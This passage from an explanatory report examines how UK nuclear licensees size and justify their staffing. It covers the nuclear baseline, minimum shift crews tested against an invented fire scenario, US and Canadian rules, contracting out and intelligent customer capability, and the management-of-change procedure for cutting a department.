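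A licensee can pass inspection while it has recorded vulnerabilities. ONR's *Hinkley Point B* (2026) reports a green rating, meaning no formal action, for a November 2025 inspection of the closed power station in Somerset, which is preparing for dismantling. The licensee used a risk assessment tool to manage its vulnerabilities, and departmental managers took responsibility for their own areas.

### Keeping the record current

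Licensees should update the baseline as they carry out each change, because an out-of-date baseline can mislead them about the effect of further cuts. In its baseline guide, ONR also expects a review at least once a year, even if little has changed, to find anomalies. Its 2026 inspection guide is looser, with the frequency of reviews in proportion to the scale and rate of change. A review can reveal unauthorised changes, or minor changes that have together altered a department. The Safety Directors Forum adds that a newcomer should not be recorded as holding a baseline role until there is evidence that they are competent, or the company is managing any remaining gaps in their competence.

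An inspection of Sellafield's special nuclear materials plants in October 2025 found the baseline in reasonable order. According to ONR's *Sellafield* (2025), which gives a green rating, the site understood its baseline and was adjusting it for recent and expected changes. The agreements between plants in a related record of minimum staffing needed updating. The inspector also advised the company to keep monitoring fatigue, because staff were working excessive hours. Sellafield replied that staff availability had improved. Long hours can also mean that a baseline is too small or that too many of its posts are empty.

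One fixed baseline may never be right for a site that is growing or closing. ONR accepts a series of baselines, each matched to a stage of the work, with "hold points" at which the licensee confirms that it has the necessary people before continuing. It also expects every licensee to have a way to plan its medium- and long-term staffing.

Sellafield fell short on this in February 2026, at two old silos from which it is retrieving radioactive waste. ONR's *Sellafield Site* (2026) gives green ratings for training and staff competence, but amber for LC 36. Operations had improved, and merging the two silos into one unit had already brought benefits. However, it was unclear how the unit would operate in future, and planning for people and skills was not mature enough to support the retrieval programme. The inspectors were concerned about the people the site would need later, which a list of current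 posts cannot show.

### A baseline for security, pollution and ordinary accidents?

Nuclear sites also employ people to prevent sabotage, pollution and ordinary workplace accidents. Some licensees have added these people to the baseline and call the result an "organisational baseline", while others keep a separate baseline for each subject. The industry has not settled which is better. The working group behind the industry guide briefly tried the wider version in 2024 and now sets out arguments on both sides.

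Supporters of a wider baseline can point out that the organisational failures that cause nuclear accidents also cause other accidents. One of the Safety Directors Forum's examples is the fatal explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, which followed the transfer of key experts away from the plant. Environmental permits also require enough competent people, so a single set of procedures might satisfy several regulators and leave staff less confused about which changes need formal assessment. The case for a wider baseline is strongest at a site that has removed most of its radioactive material, where a fall or a fire may be more likely to kill someone than a nuclear accident.

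The main objection is that the baseline would become too large. The Safety Directors Forum's examples of conventional safety roles include people who assess computer workstations and people responsible for preventing legionella. All of them would need competence records and succession plans, and a shortage of workstation assessors could appear in the same report to the board as the loss of the only graphite specialist. Staff might also lose track of which entries the nuclear licence requires and which the company has chosen to add. Some terms, such as "responsible person", mean different things in different specialisms. People left off a list that claims to cover the whole organisation may also feel undervalued.

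ONR lets the licensee choose between a single baseline for nuclear, security and environmental roles and separate ones, provided that it can filter out the other roles and see the state of its nuclear safety staff clearly. This seems the right condition, but the records should at least be linked, as the invented pipework team shows. If the nuclear, security and environmental departments each keep a baseline without consulting the others, all three can count the same engineer's 182 days. A shared database would expose this. The Safety Directors Forum warns, though, that in a large company a single baseline can be hard to maintain and may have no committed owner. It suggests separate baselines kept to a common standard under the same change procedure.

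## How many people must be on shift to deal with a fault or an emergency?

Many of the people in a nuclear baseline work office hours. At night and at weekends the plant may have only its minimum staffing level, and that crew must be able to deal with an accident until help arrives. A licensee can work out task by task how many people the crew needs and then test that number, which it can rarely do for the rest of the baseline.

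ONR judges the result against its safety assessment principles, a published set of standards for safety cases. Under EHF.5, the licensee should analyse the tasks important to safety, including whether people can complete them in the time available. Under EHF.11, it should have enough competent people to run the plant in every operating state. Under AM.1, its plans should identify how many operators and other staff each type of accident requires, and what skills they need. ONR's *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation* (2023), a guide mainly for human factors inspectors, explains what to look for in the analysis.

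### From a fault to a number

The licensee first chooses the credible faults that would demand the most from the crew, which are not always the most dangerous. ONR gives the example of a task that contributes less to overall risk but has no clear procedure, so operators have more to decide than they would after an automatic shutdown.

For each fault, the licensee lists every task, when it must start and finish, and how many people it takes. The list must include work outside the control room, such as turning valves by hand, fighting fires and measuring radiation, as well as any step that a second person must check. The licensee then assigns people to the tasks and looks for times when one person would have to do two tasks at once.

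Suppose a power station proposes a night crew of eight: a shift manager, two control room operators, and five field operators who also form the fire team. At 3 a.m. a fire in an electrical room shuts down the reactor and disables a cooling pump. Two people must start the standby pump by hand, one to operate it and one to check.

| Task | Minutes after the alarm | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct the response and alert the authorities | 0–60 | 1 |
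| Control the reactor's cooling | 0–60 | 2 |
| Fight the fire | 5–45 | 5 |
| Start the standby pump by hand | 15–30 | 2 |

These tasks need ten people between minutes 15 and 30, but the crew has only eight, so two field operators would have to leave the fire to start the pump. An average over the hour does not show this shortage. The tasks take 410 minutes of people's time and eight people have 480 minutes between them, so on average the crew is busy 85% of the time and appears to be just large enough.

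ONR therefore wants the analysis to cover peak demand as well as the total. It also warns inspectors about a rule of thumb, with no empirical basis, that a workload of 50–80% is acceptable. ONR suggests that a reasonable workload might be below 50% for a task that needs constant vigilance.

The station could add two people to every shift. It could instead install a pump that starts automatically, which would be a plant modification under LC 22, or show that the reactor does not need the pump until the fire is out. Training people to do each other's jobs sometimes helps too, but it can remove a safeguard. For instance, a mechanic who learns to disconnect a motor no longer needs an electrician, but the safety case may have relied on a second person checking the work.

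### Testing the crew

The times in such a table are partly guesses. The cheapest way to check them is a walk-through, in which staff talk through the fault step by step. ONR lists a method that HSE (2001) published for chemical plants, which tests how quickly and reliably a crew would detect a problem, diagnose it and return the plant to a safe state. HSE designed it to flag crews that are too small, not to calculate the right number. A site that fails may be able to fix the problem without hiring.

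A simulator gives better timings for work in the control room, but it cannot measure how long a field operator takes to find the right valve in the dark. The licensee needs an on-site exercise to measure that. At a new plant, the licensee can hold these exercises before any nuclear material arrives.

*REGDOC-2.2.5, Minimum Staff Complement*, guidance from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, recommends that plants regularly hold drills using only the minimum crew. This is sensible because an exercise on a weekday afternoon can draw on dozens of people who are at home for about three-quarters of the hours in a year. ONR has adopted almost word for word the Canadian list of what the crew must demonstrate, which includes carrying out the procedures in time, stabilising the plant, communicating effectively and keeping track of what is happening.

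### Sixty people for ten posts

If the station accepts that it needs ten people on shift, it must employ about 60. Filling one post all year takes 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours. A person contracted for 1,950 hours a year and available for 75% of them supplies about 1,460, so each post needs about six people. Removing one post from the shift therefore saves about six salaries, which gives a company a strong reason to look for posts it can do without.

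Suppose the station has only 54 people for its ten posts. Each must work about 11% more, or roughly 13 extra twelve-hour shifts a year. Ten people still turn up every night, so somebody who checks only the minimum staffing level will find nothing wrong. The shortage will appear in the overtime figures and eventually in the crew's fatigue.

ONR advises against scheduled shifts longer than 12 hours. It quotes a 2001 paper by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which cites studies suggesting that fatigue on longer shifts can make errors more than two to three times as likely. The studies cover many industries, so the figure for a reactor crew is uncertain. ONR also recommends 11 hours off between shifts, 48 hours off after two or more consecutive night shifts, and no more than three night shifts in a row. It wants licensees to avoid scheduling safety-critical work for the hours between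 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. where they can. But accidents can happen at any hour, so a licensee should not assume a well-rested crew when it estimates how long each task will take.

Shift handovers complicate the staffing calculation. Two 12-hour shifts fill the day, leaving no time for the outgoing crew to explain, for example, which pump is out of service and why. A 20-minute overlap at each handover would use about 2,400 hours a year across ten posts, the work of nearly two more people, and would take each shift over ONR's limit, which includes handovers. Eight-hour shifts leave room for an overlap within the limit but add a third handover every day. ONR prefers them for complex or monotonous work.

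If one of the ten falls ill at midnight, the crew is below its minimum until a replacement arrives. ONR looks for evidence that the licensee can call people in quickly, and CNSC wants a written procedure for reducing the risk in the meantime. Call-in staff are little help with the early tasks in an accident. In the invented fire, somebody who lives 40 minutes away would arrive ten minutes after the standby pump should have been running. If someone on the next shift is late, a member of the outgoing crew has to stay on, so a rule that protects the minimum can worsen fatigue.

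### Several reactors on one site

A site with two reactors can save money by sharing staff between them. Having one five-person fire team instead of two would save about 30 salaries on the figures above. ONR wants inspectors to ask whether shared staff understand the safety case for each reactor, whether they have time for both in an emergency, and whether differences between the reactors could cause them to make mistakes. A shared team also cannot attend both reactors at once, which matters most if an earthquake or a power cut affects both.

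At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 cut off power to several reactors, and three of them melted down. The crews had to deal with all the affected reactors at once, while flooding and debris made it hard for anyone to help. A year later the NRC asked every American nuclear power plant to reassess its staffing for an event that hit all its reactors together, cut off their power and blocked access to the site. Relief staff cannot be part of the early response to such an event because they cannot reach the site.

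The Canadian guidance already covered accidents at several reactors, including those caused by earthquakes. CNSC first published it in 2007 and has since reissued it without changing the requirements. It contains no figure for how long a crew must manage alone. Pickering, a large station near Toronto, had based its minimum staffing on a loss of coolant at one reactor and relied mainly on its operations staff to work it out. Its owner re-examined the minimum under the new guidance.

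### The concern about Sizewell B

The *Sunday Times* claim about Sizewell B, British Energy's pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, also concerned emergency cover. The newspaper based the claim on the leaked draft of the 1999 audit. *Nuclear Engineering International* later gave a milder version, reporting that staffing for a severe accident "may become too low".

British Energy's spokesman, Mark Whittet, replied that the draft was about technical support staff. He also told Nuclear Engineering International that the licence required the company to maintain the resources for emergencies, but this requirement is no evidence that the company had enough people. The distinction between support staff and station staff does not remove the concern either. In a severe accident, when the fuel is melting, the shift crew depends on specialists for advice, and the auditors thought some of those specialist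 teams were too small. The newspaper's claim still looks exaggerated, since the auditors saw no immediate danger, but a timed exercise with the night crew and the specialists it could reach would have been a better answer than British Energy's.

### Fixed numbers in America, licensed numbers in Canada

In Britain the licensee proposes and justifies its own minimum shift staffing. The United States has set minimum numbers of control room operators by regulation since 1983. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) explains that before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a plant needed only one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. The 1983 rule requires more, such as two operators and two senior operators on shift for a single reactor at power.

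A fixed minimum number of staff is easy to check. In November 1994 both operators at Shearon Harris in North Carolina left the control room while the reactor was at power, according to the NRC's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995). A senior operator and three unlicensed trainees remained. One of the trainees realised that no licensed operator was supervising him, and the senior operator paged one to come back. The control room had been below the legal minimum for about four minutes.

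The 1983 numbers cover only licensed operators. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Staffing* describes the separate requirements that followed for fire brigades and emergency staff. The NRC also encouraged plants to have one senior operator also serve as shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew understand an accident. A plant could meet each of these requirements separately and still need one person in two places at once, as happens at minute 15 in the invented example.

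Canada combines a fixed number with an analysis of each plant. According to Dolecki and McRobbie's *Minimum Shift Complement*, the licensee must show that the crew can "control, cool and contain the reactor" after any credible event, and the plant's licence then specifies the number and qualifications of the staff who must always be present. CNSC also wants the cover sheet of each accident procedure to state how many people the procedure requires. This approach seems better than the American rule because the number suits the plant and an inspector can still check it by counting the crew.

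### Smaller crews for new reactors

Small modular reactors produce less power than conventional ones and are largely built in factories. Their developers argue that these reactors need fewer operators. Many of the designs cool themselves without pumps after a shutdown, and automation does more of the routine work. The NRC accepts that its 1983 staffing numbers, which it based on large water-cooled reactors, could be too high or too low for other designs.

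NuScale persuaded the NRC that its plant design did not need a separate shift technical advisor. The NRC relied on a staffing test of the control room, an analysis of the operators' tasks, the design of the displays and the training programme. It also noted that the plant depended less on operators' actions, that a second senior operator would be available, and that the crew would have ample time to ask off-shift staff for help. This is the right kind of evidence, but none of it came from operating a NuScale plant because nobody had yet built one.

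ONR is more cautious about such arguments in general. It cites some evidence that computerised controls and new design features do not necessarily reduce the number of staff a plant needs. If a developer claims that passive cooling gives operators more time, ONR wants engineering analysis to support the claim. The number of people needed on shift depends mainly on how slowly an accident would develop in the real plant. The shift can be small if the crew has days to respond, because specialists can travel to the site, but the crew already there would have to cope alone if a fault that the designers overlooked shortened this to an hour.

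The United States has moved away from fixed crew numbers for plants licensed under Part 53, a new set of regulations. Under *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, a section of the online federal code (eCFR), the applicant proposes its own crew and the NRC approves it as part of the licence. The same section requires the company to keep to the approved number until the plant has shut permanently and the fuel has left the reactor. The crew must have access to someone who knows the plant and has either a degree in engineering or physical science or a professional engineer's licence. The NRC's guidance allows this person to be off site.

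Part 53 bases its staffing requirements on how much a plant depends on its operators in an accident. If a plant depends on them, the applicant must support its staffing plan with human factors analysis. A "self-reliant-mitigation" plant, which meets set criteria for dealing with accidents without operators, needs only enough of them to monitor its reactors continually and keep someone responsible at all times. They must still be able to shut a reactor down immediately from wherever they are. The less demanding rule is reasonable if the design works as claimed, but it makes adequate staffing depend heavily on classifying the plant correctly.

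More changes may follow. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a complete revision of American nuclear regulations, and the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists a separate licensing rule for microreactors, which are smaller still. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed replacing prescriptive security and fitness-for-duty regulations with performance-based ones. The fitness-for-duty regulations include limits on working hours. A plant can waive these limits only if it meets four conditions, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*. Hale (2026) reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that a September 2026 proposal would add flexibility in licensing control room staff at both existing and new plants. That proposal concerns who may operate a reactor, not how many operators it needs.

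Even a reactor that needs no operators in an accident needs other people on site. A Part 53 staffing plan must also cover fire brigades, radiation protection, security and maintenance. In the hypothetical fire, a reactor that cooled itself could free the two people in the control room and the two at the standby pump. The fire would still need five people and someone to direct them.

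## How much safety work can a licensee contract out?

A licensee can hire other companies to write its safety cases, maintain its cranes and even run its fire crew, but it cannot hand over its responsibility for safety. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors, traces this to the Nuclear Installations Act, which makes the licensee responsible for complying with the licence. If a contractor makes a bad weld, the licensee still has to answer for it. The contractor may have to as well, because it shares legal accountability for the safety of its own work on the site.

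The Act also makes the licensee pay for injury or damage from a nuclear accident, up to set limits, whether or not anyone was at fault. ONR's predecessor, the NII, argued in 1999 that because the licensee cannot pass this liability on, it must control the site through its own staff. The limit on contracting depends on what the licensee must still be able to do for itself, and neither the NII nor ONR has set a maximum percentage of contractors.

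### What the licensee has to keep

ONR uses the term "core safety capability" for the knowledge, experience and resources that a licensee must keep in-house to stay in control of nuclear safety. It is part of the nuclear baseline and includes managers and operators as well as technical specialists. The two functions within it that are most relevant to outsourcing are the design authority and the intelligent customer.

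The design authority is the group that understands the plant's design and keeps it sound until the end of decommissioning, by which time most of the original designers will have retired or died. In *Design Authority Capability* (2025), ONR expects it to know why the design is as it is, including the research, calculations and assumptions behind it. Suppose the operators of a power station want to replace a corroded pipe with a thinner one that is easier to buy. The design authority should know why the original pipe was that thick, and it can refuse the change. It can also recommend that the plant stop operating. ONR therefore wants it to be independent of the operators and to have a reporting line to the board.

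The design authority can assign detailed knowledge of some systems to "responsible designers", often the companies that designed them. ONR says the design authority should be able to reproduce a design calculation if necessary, but accepts in a footnote that this will normally happen through a close contract with the responsible designer. Much design knowledge can therefore be held outside the licensee, provided that somebody inside understands the results and what they mean for the rest of the plant. ONR never counts a responsible designer as core safety capability, however long it stays. A company building its first power station may initially depend on the vendor for most of the design knowledge, and must plan how much to take over and when.

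Defence sites are an exception. The design authority for submarine reactors and nuclear warheads is separate from the licensee, which has to co-operate with it intelligently.

An intelligent customer can recognise when work is needed, specify it, set the standard, supervise the contractor, and judge whether to accept the result. This has little to do with purchasing skill, since a procurement manager may get a stress analysis of the new pipe on time and at a low price without noticing that it assumes the wrong steel. Several people usually share the function, and they can give more attention to work that matters more for safety. ONR regards the board as the ultimate intelligent customer and thinks its members should be trained for the role.

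### From the 1999 test to the present guide

The idea is older than the audit of British Energy. The NII had set out principles on a licensee's own expertise in its 1994 notes for licence applicants, and had been developing them since. Appendix 1 of the audit explains how the inspectors applied them. It suggests that an inspector ask any group that claims to be an intelligent customer, "could you do the work yourself if the contractor was to disappear?", and then ask when the group last did such work.

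The NII included the second question because it thought that specialists lose their grasp of important details without hands-on practice. It wanted in-house staff to take part in research, help develop standards and do the original thinking on the most hazardous parts of the company's business. They also had to notice what was missing from a safety case, which is harder than checking its contents.

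The current guide sets a lower expectation. When a contractor prepares a safety case, ONR expects the licensee to check the method, data and assumptions, understand the limitations of the analysis, and lead the presentation of the arguments to the regulator. The licensee does not have to be capable of the detailed analysis itself. The 1999 appendix also allowed for teams that could not do the work but could specify and lead it, so the two versions differ less than they seem to, though the emphasis has moved from doing the work to judging it.

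The newer standard is more realistic, because few companies could keep a full team for every kind of computer modelling a reactor needs. It is also easier to satisfy on paper, since an engineer who last ran such a model ten years ago can still sign a review form. ONR partly guards against this by telling inspectors to ask for real examples, such as how the licensee wrote a specification, compared the bids and decided that the finished work was good enough. The old question of when somebody last did the work would still be worth asking.

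### Who counts as part of the organisation?

A licensee's core safety capability can include people it does not employ. ONR considers direct employment to be generally the most secure source of this capability, but it also accepts staff on secondment from a parent company, provided they cannot all return there without arrangements to replace them. It also accepts some "embedded contractors", even in the role of intelligent customer. These people come from outside firms but go through the licensee's own induction and competence checks, work to its procedures and need no more supervision than an employee would.

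The Safety Directors Forum sorts outside organisations and workers, which it calls service providers, into three categories:

| Category | What the provider does | In the nuclear baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fills a lasting role that safe operation continuously needs | Yes, marked as a contractor |
| 2 | Does a specific task that the site does not need continuously | No, but the licensee's staff who oversee the work are |
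| 3 | Performs a function the licensee does not directly control | No |

Three invented cases show how far the categories help.

A safety-case author hired through an agency to cover a busy six months may still be with the licensee four years later. The Forum puts contract authors who cover abnormally high workloads in category 2, so the author starts there. After four years the workload is no longer abnormal, and the author belongs in category 1 and in the baseline, with a succession plan. The guidance sets no date for this change, and a manager under orders to keep headcount down has a reason to overlook it. If the agency also sells safety analysis to the licensee, an author acting as intelligent customer could end up judging their own agency's work.

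Suppose the licensee has eight authors, five of them from agencies. Every post is filled, but the company could lose most of the team when the contracts end. ONR and the Forum both want licensees to keep the balance between employees and contractors under review, but neither specifies what it should be. ONR allows like-for-like replacements to be exempt from the change procedure, but not if the replacement is a contractor.

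The crane maintenance firm is an easier case. It visits twice a year, so it belongs in category 2 and its mechanics stay out of the baseline. Somebody at the licensee must know what the crane lifts, what the safety case assumes would happen if it dropped a load, and whether the firm has done the job properly. That person's role belongs in the baseline. The licensee would probably fail the 1999 test, because its own staff could not rebuild the crane's gearbox. This hardly matters if the licensee can stop lifting until it finds another firm, but it matters much more if the crane is forty years old, only one firm understands it and the site needs it to move fuel to safety. ONR expects the licensee to have identified such a dependency and be able to explain what it would do if the contract ended.

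"The fire service" can mean the public fire brigade or a crew stationed on the site. The public brigade is in category 3, since a licensee cannot decide how many firefighters the local authority employs or which fire they attend first. The Forum mentions a fire service among the site services that minimum staffing can include. If the licensee hires a company to provide the site crew, those firefighters belong in category 1, whatever they are called in the contract, because they fill a role the site needs at every hour of the year. To close the site crew and rely on the brigade, the licensee would have to show that nothing in its safety case needs firefighters before the brigade can arrive.

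### Why use contractors at all?

Licensees use contractors to get scarce skills, carry out particular projects and cope with planned changes in workload. Without contractors, a licensee that needed twenty extra engineers for a two-year project would have to recruit them and then make them redundant, and it would have to justify this as an organisational change.

Contractors can also be better at the work. If a licensee needs a certain analysis once every five years, a specialist firm that does it for several customers will have more recent practice than any employee, and would give a better answer to the NII's second question. The 1999 auditors thought British Energy relied too heavily on outsiders, but said they did not oppose using contractors in itself. The English licensee had long-term "partners", most of them well established in the nuclear field. The Scottish one had "satellite offices",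 outside firms from which it could choose named individuals who met its own competence requirements. The auditors saw that this could make the advice more consistent, but found that the arrangement had grown until it weakened the company's claim to be in control through its own staff.

### How outsourcing goes wrong

The most predictable problem is that contractors make work for the staff who remain. The invented pipework team has six people, who each supply 182 days a year, and 1,050 days of work to do. If the company removes two posts and pays a contractor for the 364 days of work they covered, the other four people have 728 days for the remaining 686 days of work. But if specifying and checking the contractor's work takes one day for every four that the contractor works, it adds 91 days, and the team is 49 days short. The ratio is invented, and a familiar contractor might need less checking,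 but a licensee that leaves supervision out of the calculation altogether will repeat British Energy's mistake.

A subtler problem is that expertise moves to the supplier. The four engineers now spend more time reading other people's calculations and less doing their own. The auditors warned that British Energy's partnerships could deprive its staff of chances to develop technically and eventually cause the company to lose control of its safety cases. They told the English licensee to decide which control and instrumentation tasks only its own staff should do. The loss of expertise tends to get worse, because a team that is out of practice has good reason to contract out the next piece of work too.

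A licensee may also lose a supplier that goes bankrupt, gets a new owner or decides that nuclear work is no longer profitable. The auditors found that neither British Energy licensee had workable contingency plans for losing a key contractor. ONR currently advises licensees to consider whether they have enough competent in-house staff to look after the plant until a replacement arrives. It also wants them to have a strategy in case responsible designers disappear, which seems wise because plants may outlast the companies that built them.

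Subcontracting makes all of this harder to see. In 1999 the auditors wanted an urgent review of the English licensee's partnership on structural integrity, to check that the partner's own subcontracting was appropriate and that everyone doing the work was qualified. In its guide, ONR now tells licensees to avoid unnecessarily long supply chains. It cites the construction of reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, the Buncefield oil depot explosion and the Deepwater Horizon blowout as cases where decisions about contractors contributed directly to what went wrong. ONR does not explain how, so the cases justify caution but don't help a licensee decide how many contractors are too many.

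### Recent findings at Sellafield and Hinkley Point C

ONR's clearest recent criticism of an intelligent customer concerns Sellafield's purchase of three-cubic-metre boxes from the manufacturer Stainless Metalcraft. ONR inspected both companies in March 2025 and found good control of materials and records but numerous shortfalls in management systems and the control of welding quality. It also found that the intelligent customer arrangements needed improvement, and gave an amber rating. Sellafield agreed with the findings. When inspectors returned in February 2026, ONR rated the improvements green and closed both formal issues it had raised.

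Across the two visits, ONR rated the work under the licence conditions on records, management systems and the construction of new plant, and under the general duties of manufacturers in health and safety law, but gave no rating for LC 36. A count of LC 36 findings alone would therefore miss some of the best evidence on whether licensees can control their contractors.

Sellafield also had to deal with quality problems at Severfield, which makes steelwork for its projects. ONR followed up on findings from November 2024 to check whether the improvements had lasted, and gave a green rating for the condition on new plant.

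The largest test of a British intelligent customer is probably Hinkley Point C, the twin-reactor power station that EDF's subsidiary NNB GenCo is building in Somerset. In 2016 it emerged that the Le Creusot forge in France, which supplies major components for the project, had falsified records. The discovery prompted ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector’s Inspection of NNB GenCo Ltd.’s Supply Chain Management Arrangements* (2018). NucNet's *UK Regulator Says Improvements Are Needed In Hinkley Point C Supply Chain* reports that the overall rating was amber and that quality assurance, self-assessment and learning lessons were among the areas needing improvement.

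Later inspections have gone better. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2025) judged that the licensee and the sampled contractors were managing construction records adequately, including the licensee's review and acceptance of them. It saw a risk that the arrangements would not cope as the volume of work grew, but considered the precautions adequate. In May 2026 inspectors examined how the company governs commissioning (the testing of plant before it operates) and oversees the alliance that will do much of that work. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) gives green ratings for management systems and commissioning.

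## How must a reorganisation be justified before it goes ahead?

A licensee has to justify a reorganisation through a procedure called management of change. The licensee compares its current organisation with the proposed one, works out what could go wrong, and takes precautions before anybody moves or leaves. The same procedure covers staff cuts, department mergers and office moves.

A hypothetical power station has 24 posts in its engineering support department. The staff design modifications, investigate faults, monitor ageing pipework and look after the drawings and spare parts. Eight of them also share an on-call rota to give technical advice in an emergency, and the emergency plan requires at least six people on that rota. The company wants to save money by cutting the department to 18 posts.

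### Choosing a category

The first step is screening, an early judgement of whether the change could affect nuclear safety. Screening has to cover projects that nobody thinks of as reorganisations. For example, a small change to a process can create a need for new procedures and training (Energy Institute, *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change*, 2020).

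The person screening the change also gives it a provisional category, which somebody independent later checks. Licensees usually have four categories, though some use letters or scores instead of numbers. ONR gives these examples:

| Category | Possible effect on nuclear safety standards | Examples | ONR's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction, with possible effects on and off the site | Sale or merger of a licensee; large-scale downsizing or outsourcing of a function significant to nuclear safety | Must agree before the change proceeds |
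| 2 | Significant reduction, possibly across much or all of a site | Changes to a whole department or to shift patterns; a significant cut to a team with a safety role | Gets at least 20 working days' notice and can require its agreement |
| 3 | Minor reduction, possibly affecting one plant, department or business unit | A small cut to a team; moving responsibilities between departments | Can sample the register of changes and call in a proposal |
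| 4 | Negligible or none | Staff leaving when a project ends; cutting a team with little or no safety role | As for Category 3 |

The cut from 24 posts to 18 belongs in Category 2. It affects a whole department, removes a quarter of a team that does safety work, and could weaken the site's response to an emergency. It is probably not Category 1, because it concerns one department on one site and does not undermine the basis on which ONR granted the licence. The same cut at all the company's power stations would match another of ONR's Category 1 examples, a change involving more than one site. ONR expects licensees to put borderline cases in the higher category.

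The category depends on the harm that could follow if the company conceived or carried out the change badly, with no credit for any precautions it plans to take. ONR therefore would not allow the department's manager to argue for Category 3 on the grounds that a new computer system will do much of the work of the six people.

This is because the category determines who checks those precautions. If the promise of a computer system could lower the category, ONR would get no notice of the change, and perhaps nobody senior would ask whether the system worked. British Energy's managers relaxed their promised precautions in the 1990s, so a promise is a poor reason for less scrutiny. Some well-planned changes will get more attention than they need, but that seems acceptable because a high category does not stop a change from going ahead.

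### What ONR can and cannot insist on

The agreement in the table is a "derived" power, which ONR has only because the licensee has written it into its own procedure. It is not one of ONR's legal powers under LC 36. Derived powers can also include notification, acknowledgement and specification, but ONR reserves approval, consent and direction for its legal powers.

A licensee would still be unwise to ignore a derived power, because LC 36 requires it to implement its arrangements, and starting a Category 1 change without ONR's agreement would breach them. If ONR had approved that part of the arrangements, the licensee would also need ONR's approval to remove the power.

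ONR is not quite consistent about whether licensees must provide these powers. It tells inspectors that arrangements can be adequate without them, but later says it expects the arrangements to bar Category 1 changes until ONR agrees. A licensee that left them out would probably have to explain why.

The company must send ONR its proposal for the engineering department at least 20 working days before the planned start. If ONR says in writing during that time that it wants to review the proposal, the company has to wait for ONR's agreement. An inspector then arranges an assessment and writes a report on it. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a formal document permitting the change. If ONR decides not to intervene, it should tell the company in writing, and the company can then start early.

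Four weeks is a short time to examine a plan that may have taken a year to write, so ONR encourages licensees to discuss the plan with it sooner. If a redundancy programme requires statutory consultation, ONR expects these talks to begin before the consultation. Otherwise, staff may already know which posts will be cut before an inspector questions the plan.

### Finding out what the department does

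The risk assessment should start with the aim of the change. The Safety Directors Forum warns that organisations sometimes choose a solution before they have defined the problem. If the only aim is to save money, the licensee should ask whether it could save the same amount elsewhere, and compare the effects on safety. For larger changes, ONR expects the licensee to explain why it chose one option over the others.

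The best short description of the next step is in HSE's 2003 information sheet *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, written mainly for the oil, gas and chemical industries. It recommends "mapping", in which the company lists everybody the change will affect, the tasks they do, the skills and time each task needs, and who will do it afterwards. The list has to include paperwork, communication and emergency duties as well as people's main jobs. The company then looks for tasks assigned to nobody, people with too much to do, and tasks that one person would have to do at the same time.

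The company can turn the map into a workload assessment. With the same utilisation factor as the pipework team in the earlier example, each person supplies 182 days a year, so 24 people supply 4,368 days. The department has 4,200 days of work. After the cut, 18 people would supply 3,276 days, and the company proposes to reduce the work to match:

| Proposed change to the work | Effect on the department (days a year) |
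|---|---|
| New computer system for drawings and records | −400 |
| Procurement department takes over spare parts | −250 |
| Contractor takes over some pipework inspections | −240 |
| Engineers stop writing some routine reports | −100 |
| Engineers supervise the contractor | +60 |
| Total | −930 |

That leaves 3,270 days of work for people who can supply 3,276, so the plan just balances. But the procurement department has gained 250 days of work, which is more than one person's job. A manager who assessed only the engineering department would not notice if procurement had nobody to do the extra work.

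The figures also depend on knowing what people do. HSE and ONR want licensees to consult the staff who do the work, because much of what they know isn't in any procedure or job description. In this case, an engineer might explain that ordering spare parts takes technical judgement as well as clerical work. When a manufacturer stops making a seal, somebody has to decide whether the substitute will survive the heat and radiation inside the plant. If those decisions take 50 days a year and nobody in procurement can make them, the work has to stay with the engineers, and the new department is 44 days short.

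The company could keep a nineteenth post, or it could train someone in procurement to make the decisions and check that this person is competent. Staff facing redundancy have an interest in making their jobs sound difficult, so the company should check what they say against records of past orders. HSE acknowledges the emotions and agendas involved, but warns managers not to miss serious problems hidden among natural complaints.

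An annual total does not show whether staff could handle an emergency on a particular night. For large or complex changes, HSE therefore recommends testing the new organisation against realistic emergencies as well as mapping its tasks. The company could imagine a pipe leaking on a Saturday evening and ask which of the 18 people would be on call, whether that person would understand the pipe, and whom they could phone if they did not.

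Some licensees also use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured method for finding weaknesses in industrial plant. According to the Safety Directors Forum, people from the affected departments work through a list of keywords under an independent chair and record the causes and consequences of each risk. For a reorganisation, the risks include unclear accountability, lost corporate memory, low morale and too many changes at once. Working through a list cannot reveal every problem, but it makes it harder for a manager to consider only the budget.

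### Getting from 24 posts to 18

Even if 18 people could run the new department, the company might not be able to make the change safely. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* distinguishes between "where you want to get to" and "how you get there". ONR likewise expects licensees to consider the risks of the final organisation separately from those of the transition, because a company can get one right and the other badly wrong.

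A staff cut usually creates work before it saves any. Suppose a team of 24 engineers needs 300 person-days over the first six months to transfer records, write procedures and train procurement staff. Their ordinary work takes another 2,100, for a total of 2,400. Even if nobody left, they could supply only 2,184. If six left at the start, the other 18 could supply 1,638, which is 762 too few. An assessment of only the final organisation would miss this shortage.

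The company could hire temporary help, postpone less important projects or take longer over the transition. But during a longer transition, people who do not know whether they will keep their jobs may become distracted or leave. The Safety Directors Forum warns against both rushed changes and very slow ones.

For Categories 1 and 2, the licensee must identify enablers, and each one needs a result that somebody can check. The station might release two posts at each of three stages:

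| Stage | Enablers | Evidence needed before two people leave |
|---|---|---|
| First | The new records system holds the current drawings and works reliably | Engineers have used it for a month without returning to the old one |
| Second | Procurement has enough people, and some can judge substitute parts; the routine reports have stopped | Trainees have handled real orders while engineers checked their decisions |
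| Third | The inspection contractor is working, and an employee can judge the results; at least one more engineer has qualified for the emergency rota | Trial inspections, competence records and a test call-out |

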